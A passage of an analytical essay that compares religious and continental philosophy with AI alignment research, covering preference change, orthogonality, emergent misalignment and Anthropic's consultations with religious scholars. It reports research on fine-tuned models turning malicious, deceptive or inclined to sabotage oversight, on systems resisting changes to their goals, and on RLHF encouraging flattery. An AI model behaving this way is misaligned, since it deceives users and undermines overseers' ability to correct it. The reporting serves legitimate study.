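- Bob as he is at each step: −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.
- Bob as he is at the end: 10 × 100 = 1,000.

A recommendation system that counts clicks as they arrive scores each recommendation by what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is closer to scoring everything by what the person wants at the end, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. This could help explain why RLHF produces flattery.

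Always serving the original Bob isn't safe either. If he was a believer when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would keep him one, even after he began to have doubts. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him in it. Making the system look only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait works in one step.

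Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find that each either permits bad influence or rules out too much. The most cautious rule allows a course of action only if every version of the person that could arise would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. In many cases, only doing nothing meets this test. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

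Girard's theory is a particular problem for one of the eight rules, which judges the system by what the person would have come to want if the system had done nothing. If Girard is right, this rule protects the influence of Bob's friends and favourite films from the influence of the AI, rather than protecting Bob's own wants from interference, as it seems to. That influence may be worth protecting, but the developer would need some reason other than that the wants are Bob's own. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a person's wants can develop badly even without the system's influence, but they don't ask who else has shaped them.

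### Do these papers cite the older accounts?

Neither 2024 paper cites Girard, Lacan, Augustine or Aquinas. Carroll and colleagues rely on Parfit, Jon Elster's work on people who stop wanting what they can't have, and Agnes Callard's work on people who try to acquire new values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on wants that adapt to bad circumstances. These writers had already made the points the technical papers needed, generally in a form closer to economics.

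The separation isn't complete, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the Marxist philosophers Georg Lukács and Louis Althusser in a single parenthesis, to support the statement that many social norms are oppressive. This links their paper indirectly to Lacan, because Althusser's essay on ideology draws on him. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later proposal to align institutions as well as AI systems, cites "What is human agency?" by Charles Taylor, a Catholic philosopher who works in the hermeneutic tradition. Taylor argues there that people not only find some desires stronger than others but also judge some to be unworthy. Augustine would have recognised the point, though Taylor's argument doesn't depend on God.

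Lacan himself does appear in technical writing, but for his theory of language rather than for anything about what users want. *From "Hallucination" to "Suture"* (2025) uses that theory to explain why models make things up. Lacan thought that the meaning of words keeps sliding until certain "quilting points" hold it in place. The paper argues that a prompt without such points leaves the model with several readings, most of them wrong, and it proposes a method called Anchor-RAG to supply them. Most continental ideas don't get this far into technical work.

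Critics who apply these theories to AI have often focused on the machine's desires too. *Computational scapegoats*, the 2025 article by Magee and colleagues, starts with Girard and the way language models copy human text. It finds a contradiction in trying to build intelligence by imitation. People want to build AI partly because they feel they lack something, but a complete copy of a person would have to feel the same lack, and that would defeat some of the purposes people have for a superintelligence.

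The argument works only against developers who want a complete copy, and developers use post-training largely to avoid producing one. The article then discusses AI as an object onto which people project their desires, which is closer to the problem Carroll and colleagues studied.

An earlier paper by Magee, Arora and Munn, *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), says that a helpful chatbot has a "desire for desire" because it must wait for a user to want something, but concedes that the machine contains only symbols, not desire. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) uses Freud in a similar way, comparing RLHF to a weak superego, the part of the mind that enforces moral rules. Both may describe chatbots well, but an engineer would learn little from them about whether a choice between two answers reveals what a person wants.

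Karlson-Carp's *Prosthetic Desirer* focuses on the user instead. She draws on Lacan to argue that AI attracts people less with the promise of endless satisfaction than with the prospect of not having to desire at all. If she is right, people will increasingly ask assistants what they should want and be relieved to get an answer, a pattern developers could look for. Users' later choices would then be poor evidence for training the assistant, because the assistant would have supplied the preferences behind them. Carroll and colleagues' model already covers this feedback loop, but it doesn't predict that users will seek it out.

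### Thiel and the missing prediction about rivalry

Obscurity can't explain Girard's absence from alignment research. The investor Peter Thiel encountered him at Stanford and has recommended him to entrepreneurs ever since. Vice President JD Vance says he discovered Girard's ideas through Thiel and that they helped bring him to Catholicism. Thiel was also an early donor to the Singularity Institute, the alignment organisation that Muehlhauser later led, and in 2015 he was one of OpenAI's first backers.

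The version of Girard's theory that Thiel popularized may be part of the explanation. According to Douglas, Thiel uses the theory to argue that firms in a crowded market copy each other until they are indistinguishable, and that a founder should therefore do what nobody else is doing. Girard would have questioned where the founder's idea came from. Thiel's advice drops the claim that people have no desires of their own, which is the claim that conflicts most directly with preference learning, and leaves mainly a warning about competition.

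Alignment researchers also learned independently of Girard that people copy each other. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which more than 14,000 people chose songs by unknown bands. When participants could see what earlier ones had downloaded, the hits became bigger, and different songs became hits in different groups. Economists and marketing researchers also had models of such effects, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite some of them.

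Rivalry is different, because anyone could download the same song. Girard predicts that copying leads to conflict when only one person can have the thing, and that the conflict makes both of them want it more. The mathematics isn't difficult. Suppose two people want the same flat. Each has reasons of their own that give the desire a strength of 1, and adds b times the strength of the other's desire. If both settle at the same strength d, then

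d = 1 + b × d, so d = 1 / (1 − b).

With b at 0.5, each wants the flat twice as much as they would alone, and with b at 0.9, ten times as much. If b is 1 or more, both desires keep rising with every round of copying.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the kind of model that could represent this, but they don't draw the conclusion about escalation. Carroll and colleagues model one person and one AI, and suggest that later researchers could extend the model to groups by treating a group's combined preferences as the thing that changes. That would miss the rivalry, because you can't tell from a combined desire of 20 for the flat that each person would have wanted it at a strength of only 1 without the other person.

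Freund (2024), in *The age of the algorithmic society*, applies Girard to users, but treats the AI as the one people imitate. He worries that personal choice will become hard to tell from manipulation. His references include work on feedback loops in recommendation systems but none on preference learning, so the lack of engagement between the two literatures goes in both directions.

Rivalry matters little for most of the answers that people compare today. If a chatbot explains photosynthesis well to one student, other students can still get the same explanation. Rivalry would matter more for AI agents that bid for flats or apply for jobs on behalf of their users. Two agents might each learn that their user strongly wants the same flat and bid accordingly. Both would be following their users' preferences faithfully, but each bid would show the other user how desirable the flat must be.

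It is less certain that people behave this way. Girard's evidence came mostly from novels, myths and the Bible, and his claim about all desire is hard to test because a defender can always suppose an unnoticed model. Researchers could test a narrower version by running auctions in which some bidders learn that a person much like them wants the item, then checking whether those bidders bid more and enjoy winning more than the others do. They would have to tell everyone the item's resale value, because otherwise a rival's interest would also be useful information about its quality. Until someone connects such results to AI agents, the objection about rivalry remains open. It is the best candidate here for an idea that alignment researchers could have taken from Girard but did not.

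### Desires that need schooling

Developers already recognize the weakest form of the Christian objection, that people sometimes want things they shouldn't have. They train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, however much the user wants it. Augustine and Aquinas were more interested in ordinary desires that harm nobody else, and in how a person comes to have better ones.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, comes closest to this in technical work. It argues that preventing harm isn't enough, that the preferences used in training don't necessarily match human flourishing, and that AI systems should actively support flourishing. Since this could easily become paternalism, the paper wants users to decide how far a system should go. Some will want one that only follows instructions,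 while others may authorise it to hold them to their "higher-order goals", for example by asking it to stop ordering them takeaways in the evening.

Augustine's prayer shows how hard such an arrangement would be to carry out. He had the higher-order goal but wanted to put it off, so an assistant would have had to either overrule him or give him no help. The same problem arises in Carroll and colleagues' first example, in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later orders some. Technical researchers found the problem without Augustine, and he doesn't supply a rule for solving it.

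Augustine's view does conflict with the solution that Laukkonen and colleagues prefer. Under their proposal, an ambitious man could authorise an assistant to make him more disciplined in pursuit of money, and the assistant would be doing its job as long as he had chosen the goal freely and hurt nobody. For Augustine, the man's highest goal may be the most disordered thing about him. Among Carroll and colleagues' eight rules, Augustine's position is closest to the one that judges everything by a single privileged set of preferences. As Carroll and colleagues point out, somebody has to choose that set. A company with customers of every religion and none has good reason not to choose Augustine's. Developers can reasonably set that part of the objection aside when they design a general assistant, though a church training its own assistant could not.

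## Do theologians have an objection to alignment itself?

A company that doesn't build Augustine's ranking of goods into its assistant still has to build in some other ranking, and Pope Leo objects to letting a few people choose it. In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he argues that making AI behave more morally is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) interprets the passage as an allusion to models with ethical constitutions, such as Anthropic's. Leo wants people to discuss these documents and judge them by shared standards of social justice.

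A developer can't meet this objection by training a better-behaved model. If Claude followed its constitution perfectly, the views of the few people who wrote it would reach users with less distortion than they do now. Hospitals today have their own ethics committees, which may differ on how to handle a dying patient's refusal of food. If all the committees came to rely on one model, a few paragraphs written by one company's staff could affect every such case.

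The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* had already complained in 2025 about how much power over AI a few large companies hold. It also invoked subsidiarity, according to Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary on the encyclical. This Catholic principle holds that a large body shouldn't take over decisions a smaller one can make well. Applied to chatbots, it suggests that a hospital or school should settle much of how its own assistant behaves. Developers allow some of this by letting businesses that build on their models add instructions, but the developers decide how far those instructions can go.

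### Published rules and public votes

Developers can reply that they publish their rules. Anyone can read Claude's constitution or OpenAI's model spec, argue with it and point out where a model departs from it. Publishing the rules is a real check on a company, but it gives readers no say in what the document contains.

Some developers have also asked the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Roughly half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's version was about as capable as one trained on the company's, and showed less bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In 2025 OpenAI ran a similar survey of more than 1,000 people in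 several countries and changed parts of its model spec.

In each case the company chose whom to ask, turned their answers into rules and decided which rules to use. Consulting clergy, as Anthropic has also done, adds advisers but doesn't change who decides. Public discussion would also take time, and Leo says that asking for slower adoption isn't opposing progress.

A binding vote wouldn't fully satisfy a Catholic either, because Catholic teaching doesn't let majorities settle what is right. A large majority could approve rules that treat refugees or prisoners unjustly. Critics can reply that the Church's own moral teaching comes from a few bishops. Catholics answer that bishops hand on a moral law they didn't make, but that answer will persuade only people who share their faith. An atheist can still accept all of Leo's complaint about power, because it doesn't depend on that belief.

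Alignment researchers found this objection on their own. Iason Gabriel argued in his 2020 article that the main task is to find fair principles for people who disagree about morality, not to identify the true ones. But most of the papers that Smart and colleagues read didn't specify whose values were meant, so researchers have recognised the question more often than they have worked on it. Much of the remaining problem is also outside engineering; for example, no training method can give the public the power to overrule a company.

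### Duties that depend on who you are

Kush Varshney, a machine-learning researcher at IBM, gives a more technical answer in "Decolonial AI Alignment" (2024). He argues that developers who train everyone's model towards one set of values repeat what colonial rulers did when they treated their own morality as universal. He draws on a Hindu distinction between duties that everyone shares, such as honesty, and *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties that depend on a person's situation. For example, a judge and a defence lawyer should both be honest, but only the lawyer should take the defendant's side.

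Varshney wants developers to include kinds of moral knowledge they have left out, and to release models openly so that communities can adapt them to their own norms. Engineers can build what he asks for. He also co-wrote *Alignment Studio*, which describes tools for tuning a model to one organisation's rules, though its example, IBM's code of business conduct, is a very modest test of the idea.

Deciding who speaks for a community is harder. Traditional accounts of *viśeṣa-dharma* include duties that depend on caste, and many Hindus reject them. A developer who hands control to "the community" may be handing it to the most powerful people within it. Some limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, also have to hold everywhere, so someone still has to decide which duties are shared and which are particular. None of this depends on Hindu belief. Varshney's proposal is useful,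 but researchers working on pluralism had already reached similar designs in other ways.

The Talmud contains an equally precise argument about responsibility. Its general rule is that you can't excuse a wrong by saying someone sent you, because you should have obeyed God before the sender. The sage Ravina limits this rule to agents bound by the law. When the agent has no duties, as with a courtyard that acquires property for its owner, he holds the sender liable. An AI agent would presumably be treated like the courtyard, so its user or developer couldn't pass the blame to it. That conclusion is more useful to a court than to someone choosing training data.

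Islamic work is further from offering a training method. "Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence" (2022), by Amana Raquib, the engineer Junaid Qadir and colleagues, draws on the higher objectives of Islamic law, traditionally the protection of faith, life, intellect, family and property. A developer could review a product against that list, but would have to write the tests.

### Can a very intelligent being be bad?

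Some religious writers argue more optimistically that real intelligence brings goodness with it. Micah Redding, who runs the Christian Transhumanist Association, says in *Playing God* that the Catholic and Orthodox traditions take this view. He quotes the Orthodox theologian David Bentley Hart, who holds that the better a rational will knows the good, the more it longs for it, and concludes that "intelligence itself is alignment". If that is right, alignment researchers are worrying about a problem that greater intelligence would solve.

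The argument has roots in Thomas Aquinas. In *Question 82. The will*, from the translation of the *Summa Theologiae* on New Advent, he says that each power of the soul is directed to its own good: sight to colour, the intellect to truth, and the will to the good in general. Even a thief wants the money because it looks good in some way. Aquinas thinks people cannot help wanting happiness, just as they cannot help accepting a first principle once they understand it. But they can be happy without any particular good, such as money or fame, so they are free to want it or not. He adds that only someone who saw God directly would be unable to turn away from him, which is a claim of faith.

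On this account, wanting comes after understanding. In *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, The Respectable Thomist says that people don't start with random desires and then "hire reason as a mere calculating machine".

Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is about something very like that calculating machine. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant mind could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

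He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He also considers the reply that there are moral facts which any fully rational being would grasp and act on. He answers that even if there are, a system could plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them.

Aquinas would have agreed with much of this. In CCEL's *Whether prudence can be in sinners?* he describes a "prudent robber", who is good at planning robberies. He also takes from Aristotle the word "cleverness" for an ability that can serve good or evil, which is close to Bostrom's "intelligence". Aquinas reserves true prudence for people who deliberate, judge and act well for the sake of their whole life, and says that no bad person has it. In CCEL's *Whether there can be intellectual without moral virtue?* he explains that the other intellectual virtues don't require good character, so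 a wicked person can be an excellent geometer.

Aquinas believed in superhuman minds with bad aims. In *The Punishment Of The Demons* he says that the fallen angels kept all their natural knowledge but lost the knowledge that produces love for God, and that their wills are fixed on evil. This resembles Bostrom's reply about moral facts, in which a mind far cleverer than ours lacks the one kind of understanding that would make it good. Redding, unlike Aquinas, doesn't think Satan is a superintelligence. He sees that Satan is a difficulty for his own view, and answers that Satan is more like a parasite, an idea he supports with Dante and Girard.

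Aquinas and Bostrom also expect such a mind to be stubborn, for different reasons. Aquinas thought an angel grasps things once and for all, so it never changes its mind after its first choice. Bostrom reasons that a system is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to stop people from changing the goal.

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Ruben Laukkonen and others, applies a Buddhist idea to this last problem. It suggests that a system that understood "emptiness", the teaching that nothing has a fixed and independent nature, would hold its goals less rigidly. When prompted to reflect on this and related principles, a model gave safer answers on a benchmark and cooperated more in a simple game. But results from prompting are weak evidence of how a system with strong goals of its own would behave. Stuart Russell and his colleagues had already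 reached a similar design without Buddhism, by making a machine uncertain about what people want so that it has a reason to accept correction.

Aquinas still differs from Bostrom in holding that every will, even a demon's, wants happiness, so a machine that wanted only to count sand wouldn't have a will in his sense. But whatever we call what drives it, the machine could do enormous damage for the sake of an accurate count. Alignment researchers were therefore right to set aside the hope that intelligence guarantees goodness, and a Thomist has reasons within Thomism to agree with them.

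There are also secular reasons to doubt Bostrom's thesis. The forum essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* starts from Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom says this man could still be very intelligent. The essay argues that this isn't obvious, yet still puts the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8 per cent. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the more useful point that even if a clever machine *could* have bad goals, intelligence and goals may still be related in the machines people actually build.

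### Bad at one thing, bad at others

Developers train language models on human writing, in which character traits tend to appear together. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found how much this can matter when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. On a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, including some that recommended that AI enslave people. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code had a stated educational purpose.

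That last result would interest a moral theologian because the model picked up a different character when the apparent intention behind the code was different, even though the code was just as insecure.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. When someone who needed quick money asked for ideas, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers gave a model no examples and only rewarded it for wrong answers, which suggests that training drew on something already in the model. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a group at Imperial College London produced the effect with risky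 financial advice and with extreme sports advice.

But the spread has limits. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Training on text by real people had a broad effect only if the model was slightly misaligned to begin with or became slightly incoherent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad "yet uneven" across questions.

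To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, about 2.1 million in this case. The feature with the strongest influence was one they named the "toxic persona". Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training a model to give bad advice seems to make it play a bad character, with the rest of that character's behavior drawn from stories.

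### Do virtues and vices hang together?

A trade-press article, *Sorry Charlie, StarKist Wants AI With Good Taste*, connects these results to the view of Plato and Aristotle that virtues form a system. Aquinas held a version of that view but denied that vices form a system too. In CCEL's *Whether all sins are connected with one another?* he argues that virtues belong together because all of them follow reason, through prudence. Sinners have no such shared aim. One wants money and another wants applause, and some vices, such as cowardice and recklessness, are opposites. He thought that someone who repeatedly acts against one virtue will lose prudence, and with it every virtue in the full sense, but will keep some good inclinations and won't acquire every vice.

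So Aquinas would have expected a model trained on insecure code to become less trustworthy in general, but not to start recommending bank robbery. The experiments are some evidence against his view of vices, although the unevenness of their results supports it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) scored models on several moral scales, including one that runs between authority and subversion. The original models averaged −0.029 on that scale. Models misaligned with trivia questions averaged lower, at −0.113, and models misaligned with code averaged higher, at 0.052. The numbers are small, but they suggest that different kinds of bad training can push a model in opposite directions.

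The evidence on virtue is a little more favourable to him. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of a set of harmful requests. They trained each copy of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good responses to one kind of harmful request, either for harassment or for illegal acts. Even the copy that improved least gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often across all kinds of request. A model that had only learned to refuse would also do well on this test, so the result isn't much evidence of good character.

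In a better test, the researchers trained copies of the model on different constitutions, based on Kant's ethics, on judging acts by their consequences, on Aristotle's virtues, or on Aristotle's account of people who exist to serve others. They then asked the copies whether they would endorse 360 statements. Most copies leaned towards the ethics of their own constitution, which refusal alone can't explain. Among copies trained on a broad range of requests, the virtue-trained one was the safest and the servant the least safe. But the virtue-trained copies were also the least willing to defer to authority. A developer who wants both good character and obedience may find that they conflict and have to decide which matters more, as one would expect from Leo's objection.

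All this is virtue in a thin sense. In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek accepts that an AI might have virtue if the word means only a stable and reliable disposition that improves whatever has it, but thinks this highly unlikely on Aquinas's fuller account. Even stability is doubtful here, because in the OpenAI experiments 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Aquinas thought of virtues and vices as settled habits, and 200 good deeds would rarely undo a person's habit of dishonesty.

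Nobody seems to have predicted emergent misalignment from Aristotle's doctrine before 2025, though anyone who had read him might have warned developers that practicing one kind of conduct shapes the rest of a character. The warning would have been useful, since Wang and colleagues called the effect surprising. Aquinas's version of the doctrine, however, implies the opposite about vices. Researchers found the effect independently and have a better explanation of it.

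Aquinas's claim that opposite vices can't exist together is still worth testing. Researchers could train a model to give needlessly timid advice about money, then ask it about mountaineering. If training on any kind of bad advice gives the model a generally villainous character, it should become more willing to recommend reckless climbs. If the model learns vices separately, it should become more timid about climbing too, or not change. Developers could use the result to decide which faults to look for after a mistake in training.

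## What happened when laboratories took up humanistic and religious ideas?

Theologians had no known part in the discovery of emergent misalignment. But in autumn 2025 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research on the inner workings of models, began contacting religious thinkers. He hoped their traditions could help the company build models that choose to be good. By May 2026 Anthropic had talked to scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026).

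### Who came and what Anthropic asked

On 30 and 31 March, Greg Cootsona and 14 other Christian scholars met at least four Anthropic employees in San Francisco. They discussed how the company trains Claude, the moral framework it is writing for the model and some economic effects of AI. Cootsona, who runs an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, describes the meeting, one of the first of its kind, in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. People who attended told Scientific American that the aim was to refine Claude's constitution (*The pope is warning about AI*).

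Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic ethicist at Santa Clara University, understood that Anthropic couldn't write a rule for every case and was "looking for what works". By his account in Aleteia (2026), the company wanted Catholics in particular because the Church has 2,000 years of experience with moral formation, the shaping of character by practice, example and community. He said Anthropic wondered whether something similar was possible in a model.

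This kind of advice is hard to turn into training. The March group discussed what Claude should tell people in such despair that they might harm themselves. In another conversation, a Catholic had suggested reminding them that they are children of God and can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist had said that the problem is attachment and that we have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to combine the two, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could. Claude could ask what the person believes and answer in those terms, but it would then be choosing between the traditions, and someone in a crisis may not want to discuss religion first.

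A late April meeting brought in Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint participants. Jenna Nicholas, a Baha'i venture capitalist who spent two days at Anthropic that month, recalls in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026) that they discussed how to train a model to reduce loneliness. This is one of the more testable questions from the talks, because a developer could repeat the French trial of daily chatbot conversations using two versions of a model, only one of which encourages users to call a friend.

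Other participants drew much broader conclusions. Kadous (2026), in *The Coming Flood*, writes of an "Alliance of Meaning and Kinship" between some technology companies and faith traditions, which would resist materialism and individualism. Green said that everyone at his meeting wanted to listen, but that the question of what to do with the information remained open.

Anthropic's constitution is the most likely place for religious advice to have influenced a laboratory's practice. Anthropic sought comments on its values from people in different traditions, and journalists have reported that religious leaders helped write the constitution. But nobody has publicly identified a sentence that a religious adviser changed.

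### What the talks did to the guests

Elizabeth Dias of *The New York Times* interviewed Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers for an article that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Many of the thinkers had signed agreements not to reveal Anthropic's unpublished research. Dias reports that Anthropic's second purpose, besides moral formation, was to raise the possibility that its models are conscious.

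At a dinner in April, Mois Navon, an Israeli rabbi and former computer engineer who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of conscious machines, realised that Olah and his colleagues were talking about Claude as a conscious being. Many of the people Dias interviewed had arrived doubting that models could have feelings or self-awareness. Some stayed uneasy, many left willing to take the question seriously, and at least a few left convinced.

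The evidence that Anthropic influenced the scholars is therefore stronger than the evidence that the scholars influenced Claude. This influence may be innocent, since Anthropic knew things about its models that the scholars didn't. But some of the scholars will advise churches and governments about AI, and the agreements prevent them from discussing some of the evidence they saw.

Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it is worth trying to work out whether executives are sincere. She would rather judge companies by their actions and keep their commercial incentives in mind. Green replies to the charge of "ethics washing" that Anthropic's staff seemed sincere, and that religious thinkers would soon notice if they weren't. Both could be right, because the staff could listen sincerely and still change nothing. Véliz also worries that religious language makes companies harder to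 argue with and gives their leaders more power to inspire obedience.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to extracting moral principles from religions at all. In ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), he argues that treating religion as a rule book suits scriptural faiths, in practice mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but distorts traditions that aren't mainly systems of ethics. His criticism seems to apply to the suggestion by OpenAI's Sam Altman that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views, since averaging the Catholic and Buddhist answers to despair would produce a view that neither tradition holds.

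It applies less clearly to Anthropic, which asked how character forms, a question about practice and relationships as much as rules. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame who attended one meeting, was impressed by how rigorously the staff engaged with religion. Still, whatever the staff learn about practice must be turned into text, scores or code before it can affect Claude, and much of what Keane wants to protect could be lost in the process.

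### A conscience that Claude can call

One idea from the talks did become an experiment. In a session with scholars who work on both neuroscience and character formation, the discussion kept returning to how other people shape moral development. A mentor or sponsor can act as an external conscience, someone people can turn to when a situation pressures them to act against their values. Anthropic wondered whether a model could use something similar.

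The researchers gave Claude a tool that it could call in the middle of a task to get a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before a consequential action, and often remarked that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making process, they saw "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal tests.

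Anthropic published no figures, so "markedly" could mean a fall from 20 per cent to 15 or from 20 to 1. The company also hadn't worked out how much of the benefit came from the reminder and how much from stopping to think. Separating the two would take at least one more version of the tool, one that makes Claude pause but returns a neutral message. Suppose Claude misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs without a tool, 10 per cent with the neutral version and 8 per cent with the ethical reminder. Pausing would then account for 10 of the 12 percentage points of improvement, and the moral content for 2.

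Another version could put the same commitments in Claude's instructions at the start, with no pause. If that worked just as well, the developer wouldn't need the tool, only better instructions.

In May Anthropic promised more results soon, but none seem to have appeared. The posts listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* up to July 2026 include nothing about the tool. There is also no public sign that the company has added it to the version of Claude that customers use.

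Even if the effect is large, the tool does much less than a mentor can. A recovering alcoholic's sponsor can ask where he is calling from, notice that he is avoiding the question and ring back the next day. He may also stay sober partly because he doesn't want to disappoint her. Claude's tool has no information about the situation and returns only what Claude has already been trained to value, so it is more like a reminder card in the man's wallet. A second model that reads the task and can disagree would be more like a sponsor. Developers already use models to monitor other models, but a monitor runs whether or not anyone asks it to, whereas the man chooses to call his sponsor. Researchers could test whether choosing to ask for help matters.

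This session isn't a clear case of a laboratory learning from theology, because its scholars studied neuroscience as well as character. Confessors and spiritual directors have done this work for centuries, but sports coaches have done it too.

### Olah at the Vatican

At the Vatican's presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May, Olah said that people who leave AI to computer scientists like him are mistaken (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*). He said that mathematics, programming and science produce the machinery, but that what character to give a model and how it should interact with the world are more clearly questions for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large.

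This generous offer would give critics a real say in documents like the constitution, but it also keeps them away from the technical methods, which are the subject of some of their best objections. Augustine and Girard, for example, give reasons to doubt what a record of choices reveals, which bears on how preference learning works. The division is also hard to maintain in practice. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* had found that examples with reasons improved Claude's conduct far more than examples alone, so choosing a training method partly determines Claude's character.

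Olah asked for the Church's judgement on three matters: duties to the world's poor if AI displaces workers on a large scale, what it would mean for people and families to flourish, and the nature of AI models. He said that his team keeps finding internal states in models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and that he doesn't know what this means. Only the question about models is close to technical research, and even there he asked for discernment rather than a particular experiment.

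He also admitted that every leading laboratory, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressure that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for informed critics outside those pressures who would tell the laboratories when they are failing. The confidentiality agreements make this harder, because critics who sign can't publicly mention a problem they learn of from unpublished research, and critics who haven't signed may never hear of it.

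### The Faith-AI Covenant

Other companies have approached religious leaders. In spring 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI attended the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* says the roundtable was organised by the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva group that also works on extremism and human trafficking. Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint organisations took part. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive and a partner in the project, wants it to produce norms or principles that companies will follow. The organisers planned further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi.

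Rabbi Diana Gerson, who attended the roundtable, pointed out that religious communities have different priorities. A principle that every tradition has to agree to will probably be too general to decide hard cases, and most companies will already have something like it in their documents.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, called such efforts a distraction at best. She suspects that companies hoped to find universal ethical principles, discovered that there weren't any, and turned to religion to handle the grey areas. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that the companies ask only how to make these systems good, taking it for granted that they will build them.

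Baker's criticism is harder to answer. A covenant on how to train chatbots can't include the view that nobody should build them, so people who hold that view have little reason to take part. The same is true of Anthropic's talks. Both can still be useful, since the companies are building the systems anyway, but agreement among participants shows very little about what religious people in general think of AI.

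### A Christian test of chatbots

Some religious groups have built their own tests without waiting for laboratories to ask them. The most detailed is the Flourishing AI Christian benchmark. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare 20 models. All four authors work at Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. The paper has no funding statement, so Gloo presumably paid for the work. The company has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots serve Christians badly.

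The benchmark has 807 questions about seven areas of life. About 43 per cent have a correct answer, and the rest call for judgement. Each model answers once, with no information about the person asking. Other AI models, each acting as an expert in one area, mark the answers under two sets of criteria, one meant to suit many worldviews and the other based on Christian beliefs shared by the main denominations. The questions and scoring method are the same for both.

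| Area | Points lost under Christian criteria | Score under general criteria | Score under Christian criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 31 | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 21 | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | 19 | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | 16 | 83 | 67 |
| Relationships | 11 | 84 | 73 |
| Character | 10 | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 5 | 80 | 75 |
| Overall | 17 | 78 | 61 |

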